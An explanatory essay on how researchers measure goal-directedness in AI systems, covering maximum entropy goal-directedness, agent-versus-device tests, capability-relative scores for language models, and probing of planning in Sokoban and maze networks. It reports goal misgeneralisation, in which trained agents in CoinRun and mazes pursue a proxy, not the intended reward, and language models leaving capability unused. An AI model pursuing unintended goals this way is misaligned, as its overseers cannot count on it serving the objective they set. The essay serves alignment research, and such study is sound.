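1. Choose the decisions to predict and a utility function U, which scores outcomes as a reward function does.
2. For each average utility that some policy can achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. This gives a prediction for every level of competence, so a system doesn't have to be perfect to count as goal-directed.
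3. Take the prediction that best matches the actual policy π, and subtract the score of a uniform guess.

As a formula,

MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ].

π′ ranges over the policies from step 2, and D ranges over the decisions. Pa_D is the information a decision can depend on, and |D| is the number of options. E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

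For a single decision, the policies from step 2 have the form

π′(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[U | d′, s]),

where s is the observed situation and d the choice. The number β expresses competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the better option becomes more likely. A negative β favours the worse option.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse is equally likely to see cheese on its left or right, and moves left or right. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if not. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction has β = log 2, which also gives a move towards the cheese a probability of 80%. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50, while that of a uniform guess is log ½, or −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction is certain and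 its average log probability is 0, so MEG is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. A score of 0.69 per choice means that each choice is twice as probable under the goal-directed policy as under the random one. After ten such choices, the full record is 1,024 times as probable under the goal-directed policy.

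### Three ways to place the treasure

The T-maze machine's turn at the junction is the same kind of choice, with the remembered cue in place of the visible cheese. Its scores depend on where the treasure is:

| Treasure | MEG for getting the treasure | MEG for reaching the cued side |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the cued side | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| On a random side | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always on the other side | 0.69 | 0.69 |

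The machine turns to the cued side in all three cases. In the second, both arms have the same expected utility whatever the cue, so even the most competent treasure seeker would have no reason to prefer either, and the goal doesn't help predict which way the machine turns. In the third, the machine always misses the treasure, which a β of minus infinity predicts perfectly, because MEG doesn't distinguish seeking a thing from avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version, which would make the treasure score in the third case −0.69, but they use the unsigned version for simplicity.

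The change between the first two rows is abrupt. If the treasure is on the cued side in 51% of walks, MEG for treasure is still 0.69, because a large enough β makes the choice certain however small the advantage. The score therefore reflects how consistently the machine takes the option that better serves the goal, not how much it gains by doing so.

"Reaching the cued side" never scores lower than "getting the treasure" in the table, and a theorem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* explains why. If a decision affects a target only through certain intermediate variables, MEG for those variables is at least as high as MEG for the target. Here the intermediate variables are the cue and the arm the walker enters. MEG therefore can't show that the machine wants the treasure and enters the cued arm only as a means to it.

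The score also grows with the number of decisions. In the corridor of length 50, the machine makes 51 decisions with three possible outputs each. If every delay lowers the reward, its path is the only optimal one, and MEG for the whole walk is 51 × log 3, or about 56 nats. The turn at the junction, the only decision that needs the cue, contributes about 1.1 nats.

### What the score depends on

MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. When they don't know the utility function, they choose target variables and take the highest MEG for any utility function defined on them. If the only target in the T-maze is the arm the machine enters, the score is 0, because the machine enters each arm half the time. Adding the cue to the targets raises the score to 0.69. They also warn that an agent that takes instructions may not appear goal-directed unless the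 instruction is among the target variables.

At the other extreme, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the targets are its own actions. The Freeway machine, for example, would be perfectly directed at pressing "up". MacDermott and colleagues avoid this case of the non-uniqueness of goals by leaving actions out of the targets. That helps little in the T-maze, because the turn determines which arm is entered.

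The score also depends on which situations occur. Suppose a tester withholds the cue in a third of the walks and places the treasure at random in those walks. The goal predicts nothing about the turns without a cue, so MEG for treasure falls from 0.69 to 0.46, although the machine is the same. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different parts of their environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under deliberate changes to the environment might separate true goals from ones that happen to predict well.

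The third limitation is that computing MEG requires access to the environment, because one has to run other policies there and see what they achieve. Recorded behaviour isn't enough, and neither is an extracted table, as the three treasure placements show.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where the agent has to reach a goal in one corner without being blown off a cliff. In one experiment, they took an optimal policy and made a growing share of its moves random. MEG for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 nats with 10% random moves to 0.2 with 50%. When they used a neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the policy, the scores were higher but also fell, from 26.1 to 2.9.

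The other experiment measured the optimal policy's MEG as the goal was enlarged from one square to four. MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies do well when the goal is large, so success is weaker evidence of optimisation. MEG for the best utility found stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares predicted it better than the true reward did. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best utility. For the one-square goal, the utility it found scored 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8.

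Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. In one of their examples, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so wandering at random pursues cheese as well as any other behaviour. MEG is 0 there, which is also the highest score any behaviour could get. The same is true of the T-maze with randomly placed treasure. A score of 0 doesn't show that the machine lacks the goal of reaching treasure, because a machine with that goal could do no better. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that there is none.

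Rajcic and Søgaard also object that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. They are right about the choice of model, but once an observer has fixed the decisions, the targets and the environment, the score is no longer arbitrary. The 0 and the 0.69 in the second row of the table follow from where the treasure is.

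### Agent or device?

MEG compares a goal with random choice, and nearly any regular mechanism does better than that. Orseau and colleagues instead compare goals with mechanisms, which is closer to Dennett's question. They call a system a device if the observer describes it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by what it optimises. Starting from equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

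P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the probability of the recorded actions given the inputs, averaged over a set of possible agents, and M_d is the same probability averaged over a set of possible devices.

They tried this on an object moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device description had the object choose each move from the kind of cell in front of it and its last move, which gives 24 possible contexts. The agent description had it try to reach one of the balloons, with some rate of error. When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description predicted the record more than 200 million times better. It also predicted better when the object followed the walls. When the object went straight to a balloon, the agent description predicted about 940 times better. The agent description was also better when the object took 66 steps to reach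 a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach at all.

The same formulas apply to the T-maze machine's turns, with its two memory states as the contexts. Suppose the machine makes ten walks, five with each cue, and always turns to the cued side, where the treasure is. The device description has a separate unknown response rate for each cue, so it gives the record a probability of 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36. The agent description, in which the machine seeks the treasure with a single unknown error rate, gives it 1/11. The probability that the machine is an agent is then 36/47, or 77%. After 100 such walks, it is 96%.

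But this depends on which devices the observer considers. If the only device follows the single rule "turn to the remembered side" with an unknown error rate, the record also has a probability of 1/11 under that device, and the verdict is 50%. The machine is then a borderline case, like Dennett's thermostat. The record also has a probability of 1/11 under an agent that tries to avoid the treasure, since the agent's error rate may be anything up to 100%.

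Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective because it depends on the observer's assumptions and background knowledge. They discuss two ways to include all computable devices. One gives shorter programs more weight. A device program can then contain a whole planner, so describing any agent as a device adds at most that planner's length to the description. The other also penalises slow programs. Almost everything may then look like an agent, because the agent description isn't penalised for time spent planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving agents a lower prior to compensate. McGregor and colleagues point out that this approach assumes well-defined classes of agents and devices from the start.

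The test uses only behaviour, so it doesn't matter that an extracted machine can no longer learn. It can still be an agent if a goal predicts its recorded behaviour better than the available rules do.

### Would the system adapt?

A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue that a test must consider more than what a system actually does. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues also object that Orseau and colleagues' approach can't work well for simple choices, because no goal is much shorter than a policy for one binary decision. The turn in the T-maze is such a choice.

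"Discovering Agents" proposes calling a system an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Ice makes the mouse slip in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. If the probability of cheese on the right changes to 0.1 and the mouse can learn of this, it should start going left. It should also go left if the cheese is still probably on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. An experimenter changes such features one at a time and notes which changes alter the mouse's decision rule.

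A further experiment distinguishes ends from means. The experimenter cuts a variable off from its effects and checks whether the decision rule still responds to changes in it. If the response disappears, the variable mattered only because of what it led to.

By this criterion, a frozen extracted machine is not an agent. If the treasure moves to the side opposite the cue, the T-maze machine keeps turning to the cued side, because its table cannot change. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most trained policies, and about a thermostat whose heater has been replaced with a cooler, since the thermostat carries on as before.

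Their answer is to include the process that created the system. A designer who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so thermostat and designer together form an agent. If researchers reversed the cues and trained a new network, it would probably learn to turn away from the cued side. Training and policy together would then pass the test. If the treasure stopped earning any reward, training would no longer respond to its location, which suggests that reward is the end and the treasure is a means to it.

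This verdict reveals little about the extracted machine itself. If someone swapped the "up" and "down" controls in Freeway, training might well produce a machine that always presses "down". The Freeway machine and its training process would together count as an agent, even though the machine's output doesn't depend on what is on the road. Kenton and colleagues consider it an insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that makes them. Biehl and Virgo's test does not take that process into account.

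A frozen network could still pass the test by itself if its hidden state kept information from one walk to the next. A machine with extra states could record whether the last treasure was on the cued side and turn accordingly. After a reversal, it would fail once and then adapt, without any change to its table. Kenton and colleagues allow for this kind of adaptation, since their mouse can learn from earlier trials.

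MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, criticise the earlier test for giving only a yes or no. They also show that its result can depend on how someone labels the variables. Some must be marked as describing how the world works, such as the probability of cheese on the right, and others as describing what happens on one occasion. Their mouse example has the same causal structure as the earlier one, but its variables aren't labelled this way, so the test finds no agent. Changing the labels doesn't change MEG, but MEG can't distinguish a rule that would adapt from one that happens to be optimal.

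### Goal-directedness relative to capability

A system may miss a goal because it isn't pursuing it or because it isn't able to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a system's performance with what it could achieve if it used all its capabilities:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

R is the system's average reward, R₀ is the average for random choices, and R_c is the best average possible with the system's capabilities. A GD of 1 means the system makes full use of its capabilities, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative value means it does worse than chance.

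Suppose a network can remember the cue and turn either way, but finds the treasure in 80% of walks. If each treasure counts as 1, its GD is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. If the network always turned away from the treasure, its GD would be −1, so GD distinguishes seeking from avoiding. If the network had no memory, even its best policy would succeed only half the time, and the formula would give 0/0.

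Everitt and colleagues tested language models from early 2025 and earlier on tasks with up to five blocks. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy but repeatable measurements. To measure each model's ability, they also asked it to estimate the height of a single block. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing so. Most models didn't fully use their capabilities, and telling one to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

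Goal-directedness differed from task performance. On a task that involved planning and building, no model performed perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did almost as well as their separate skills allowed. The method assumes that small tasks need less motivation than large ones, and it covers only the goal in the prompt, not any goals the model acquired in training.

Testing an extracted machine for unused capabilities is hard. A language model can receive a different instruction for each skill, but the T-maze machine takes no instructions and has only one transition table. An observer can't make it report the cue without also making it walk the maze, so evidence of an unused capability would have to come from inside the network.

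The Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari proposed in 2026, instead grades how stable a system's goal is. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the test examines whether a system keeps to its goal when the situation is ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. Systems that have no representation of a goal and only react get the lowest grade for purpose. The T-maze machine's table contains no goal, but the machine doesn't quite fit this description because it acts on a memory as well as on its current input.

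In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the moves of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, with optimal routes to a goal square in a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change the model's performance. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time.

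Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal. But it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The goal predicts nearly every move, but a measure that treats the rest as random error would miss the model's tendency to move towards the key. The researchers argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to establish what a system pursues, and they also examined the model's internal activations.

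## What evidence separates pursuing a goal from repeating learned responses?

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a forum post, distinguishes behavioural goal-directedness, roughly what MEG measures, from mechanistic goal-directedness, which requires a goal inside the system and a process that pursues it.

The post explains the difference with an analogy from automata theory. A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) may have several next states for the same state and symbol, and it accepts a string if any possible path ends in an accepting state. Every NFA has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton (DFA), though the DFA may need exponentially more states. For example, a six-state NFA can recognize binary strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1 by branching at each 1 and counting four more symbols, while the smallest equivalent DFA needs 32 states.

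Both machines accept the same strings, so their behaviour can't show which is nondeterministic inside. In the post's terms, a machine is behaviourally an NFA if an NFA is the simpler description of its behaviour, and mechanistically an NFA if its internal transitions are nondeterministic. The 32-state machine is therefore behaviourally an NFA but mechanistically a DFA. Similarly, a system that looks up every move in a table could behave as if it had a goal without containing one.

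### What minimisation removes

Two programs that walk the T-maze could give the same output after every possible sequence of inputs, including sequences the maze never produces. One stores the table of the five-state machine. The other stores a map of the maze and the value of the treasure, and at each step it works out where each action would lead and takes the best one.

Both programs then have the same minimal machine, so nothing calculated from that machine, such as its number of states or a goal score, can show which program it came from.

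Minimisation also removes traces of planning. Suppose the planner sometimes considers and rejects the wrong arm before choosing the correct one, and sometimes chooses the correct arm immediately. Its internal states differ in the two cases, but minimisation merges them if its outputs agree from then on. A machine with finer states might preserve the difference before minimisation, but someone would still have to find out what those states represent.

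The forum post gives a similar example of a maze-solver that might use good heuristics or might use depth-first search, which follows one path to a dead end and then backs up to try another. A commenter objects that these two solvers might behave alike in the mazes used to train or test them, but wouldn't in all mazes, and that if they did, the internal difference would be irrelevant.

Most real systems that differ internally also behave differently in some situations, so testing more kinds of maze can separate two maze solvers. One that keeps a hand on the wall does well in many mazes but can circle a detached wall forever, while depth-first search still finds the exit. But I wouldn't call the internal difference irrelevant even if the outputs always agreed, because people also retrain and edit networks. If the treasure in a maze moves, changing one entry in a planner's map is enough, while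 a table of learned responses needs new responses.

### What the size of the table can show

The T-maze needs only two turns, so a table and a goal take about equally long to describe. The descriptions differ more in length for a walker in an open 10 by 10 grid. The walker sees the target's square once, at the start, and after that sees only its own square. A response table needs an entry for every combination of the two squares, or 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. The rule "move closer to the target and stop there" fits on one line. On a 100 by 100 grid, the table grows to 100 million entries and the rule stays the same.

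The rule doesn't fully determine the table. In 100 of the 10,000 entries, the walker is already on the target. In 1,800, it shares a row or column with the target, and only one move brings it closer. In the other 8,100, two moves bring it equally close, so the rule leaves a tie. Choosing one of four moves takes two bits, so listing the moves for the 9,900 entries where the walker isn't yet on the target takes 19,800 bits. Someone who knows the rule needs at most 8,100 bits, one for each tie, and almost none if the walker always settles ties the same way.

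A saving of at least 11,700 bits is large, but a rule that doesn't involve a target can save even more. For example, the table for a walker that always moves up also reduces to one line. A short rule shows that the responses are regular, but that regularity may come from the task. In an open grid, every shortest route consists of moves that bring the walker closer to the target, so any network trained to take shortest routes will end up with a table that reduces to a short rule, whatever happens inside the network.

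The short length of a goal description is stronger evidence for it when simple responses stop working and the goal still predicts the moves. Suppose the grid has walls that are rearranged each time. Moving closer to the target now often leads to a dead end, but "reach the target by the shortest route" is as short a description as before. Almost every square can contain a wall, so a full table of responses would need more than 10^33 entries. No network can store that many, so one that does well on new arrangements must be computing its moves. It could still be using compact heuristics that never look ahead.

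An easier test is to leave some targets out of training. If 20 of the 100 target squares never appear, 2,000 entries of the table stay blank. A network that moves straight to those targets has learned something more general than the pairs it saw, though this may only be a habit of comparing two positions and stepping in the direction of the difference.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC, a recurrent network that learns the game from reward alone, without a built-in model of the game. The most studied version has three layers and updates each of them three times per move. Its hidden state is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for every square.

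Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. They took the correct answers from the network's later actions.

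Probes reading the network's hidden state predicted its future moves far better than similar probes given only the board, so the hidden state contains information about those moves. Across a whole board, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes the network replaced a route that ran into an obstacle, or switched a box to a different target.

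To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the hidden state at squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long route. This edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table compares the success rates with those for random vectors of similar size.

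| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used standard hard levels, where a probe reading the network's hidden state predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing the hidden state with this probe changed the move as intended in 49% of cases. The success rate was 82.5% when any of the three other directions counted, as long as the push didn't obviously ruin the level. A probe for the player's own moves also predicted well, but editing with it worked only 7% of the time.

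When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. A table that maps boards to moves would also recover, because its next move depends only on the current board, so this recovery doesn't distinguish persistence towards a goal from repeating learned responses.

A table that lists one move for each board can't explain why extra computing time helps the network, because it would give the same move however often the board repeated. Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 more updates on an unchanged board, and the plan they read from it became more accurate. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six such steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. The network also gains time by walking in circles early in a level without touching a box, and six forced waiting steps removed about 75% of these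 circles. A Moore machine could reproduce the effect of waiting with extra states that count the repetitions, but its table wouldn't show why waiting helps.

In Sokoban, the player sees the whole board, so an ideal policy needs no memory, but the hidden state seems to carry unfinished computation from one move to the next. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, applied Bush and colleagues' probes to related recurrent networks with two and four layers. The four-layer network had the more complete plan at first, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves, and the two performed almost equally well.

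In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no mechanism that compares plans by their value, and reported with low confidence that the network does not search explicitly. But in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan directly from certain channels of the hidden state, without probes. Each channel holds one number per square, and a high number in a "push right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Erasing the stored values of 59 such channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Editing the box channels changed the move in 86.3% of cases.

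The weights between these channels show how the plan develops:

1. The board activates short pieces of path next to boxes and targets.
2. Each update extends the pieces, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 let a network trained on 10 by 10 boards solve a 40 by 40 level.

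Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a term from 2019 for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. They treat the channel values as a learned measure of how good a path is. Unlike the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step, this measure ignores a path's length. The network favours short paths only because they connect sooner.

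The evidence here strongly supports the process half of the mechanistic definition, but the evidence for a separate goal is weaker. Some channels mark the targets, but the tendency to bring boxes to them lies in the same weights that build the paths. The edits also changed only the route, and in Bush and colleagues' experiments the network still solved the puzzle after a successful edit.

AI systems can now reproduce part of this work. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether such networks plan. The agents had no access to the web or to the earlier results. On average, they recovered 75.8% of 11 findings from Bush and colleagues' paper. They did best with probes and less well with edits, and they missed the finding that the network searches from both ends.

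### Redirecting the goal

A more direct test is to edit whatever represents the goal and see whether the network pursues the new one. A network that looks up learned responses in a table can also pass this test. In the open grid, the table has 100 entries for each target, so replacing the remembered target with another redirects every later move. The informative cases are targets and surroundings that training didn't cover, where a table has no entries but a planner can still find a route.

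*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes an attempt to steer a network that looks for cheese in mazes. The researchers removed the cheese from 100 mazes and edited channels that respond to cheese, trying to send the network to each square in turn. They succeeded less often the farther the square was from the path to the top-right corner. Editing several channels worked better than editing one. They could also make the network ignore the cheese by subtracting one vector, or draw it to the top-right corner by adding another. The network has internal signals that affect where it goes, but the researchers couldn't use them to send it to every square.

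A small transformer trained on Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, was harder to redirect. Probes of its activations could predict its next task, but no better than probes given only the game, and editing the activations along the probes' vectors did not give it new goals. Changing its weights worked better. After a copy was retrained with a reward for a single task, such as hunting cows, transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the copy's 5 million weights into the original made it do the task as well as the copy. The transplant may only have strengthened a reflex the agent already had, since there was no sign of a long-range plan that could serve any goal.

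### Moving the reward

Researchers can also change the environment rather than the network, so that two goals that always coincided in training now require different actions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent stays competent in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. Most of their tests used feedforward networks, which carry no hidden state between steps.

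Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. An agent trained in mazes with cheese always in the top-right corner kept going to that corner after the cheese was moved. Another agent, trained to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape.

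An agent can score fairly well without pursuing the intended goal. In an experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent mostly collected coins that happened to be in its way. A low score is also ambiguous, because the agent may be unable to handle the new levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore also scores agents on the suspected substitute goal, which their training never used. The agents that did badly on the true goal did well on the substitute, so they were still competent.

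More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that performance improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could also find them elsewhere.

These experiments show which regularity a network learned, but moving the coin doesn't show whether "go right" is a goal or a habit. Langosco and colleagues tried to distinguish goals from habits in a small grid world, using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. A walker that reliably went to the target's old position was assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a walker that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The test is still based on behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues point out that their work doesn't demonstrate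 mesa-optimisation.

One of their results shows that a goal inferred from inside a network can fail to predict what the agent does. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Someone who had inferred the goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

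### Maps and plans in a language model

Arghal and colleagues tested how GPT-OSS-20B moved through grids and used probes to try to decode its representation of the grid from its activations. A nonlinear probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. In one case where it reached 75.7%, a linear probe reached only 39.1%. The nonlinear probe placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but it was poor at locating walls.

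The researchers then compared the model's moves with this decoded map. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal for the map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right on the map, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these matches may be coincidences, since a wrong move is often right for a slightly different map. The moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one.

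Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once. Before the model had written out its reasoning, the probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five all right 7.3% of the time, where guessing would give 25% and 0.1%. After the reasoning, its accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5%, but its accuracy on longer sequences fell. The model seems to represent a rough plan at first and then mainly the next move.

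The evidence that the model uses these representations is much weaker than for the Sokoban network. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from grids where the model or the goal was in a different position. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at certain places in the text. The goal's position is also written in the prompt, so finding it in the activations is less surprising than finding a route the network had to work out.

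### Can a probe recognise goals in general?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system can settle which goal it has. Different networks may pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the system, and they give the example of a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. The agent that chose the yellow gem is a real case, and it shows that an experiment can sometimes distinguish seeking an object from seeking its color, even if the original environment could not.

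El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) found that the brains of mice track progress through a task. A mouse may therefore not need an explicit representation of the goal to reach it. If some networks work this way, their behaviour could be reliably goal-directed and still fail the mechanistic definition, which requires such a representation.

To test whether probes can find goals, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating two clouds of points. They trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor nonlinear classifiers did better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network.

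The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Sorting points is a task, but these networks take no actions and have no outcome to pursue. It is also hard to identify a network's task from its raw weights. If a linear network has a hidden layer, its output depends on the product of two weight matrices, and infinitely many pairs of matrices have the same product. A classifier given the separate weights may miss their combined effect, while running the network on a few points from each task would probably reveal immediately which one it learned.

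The Sokoban researchers instead read activations while the network played, compared them with its later moves, and then changed them to see what happened. The failure with raw weights casts little doubt on that method, but more on the possibility of a universal detector that could recognise a goal in any network. Even so, internal plans can take a similar form in separate networks. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of path channels and path-extending weights in four more independently trained Sokoban networks, though all of them shared one design.
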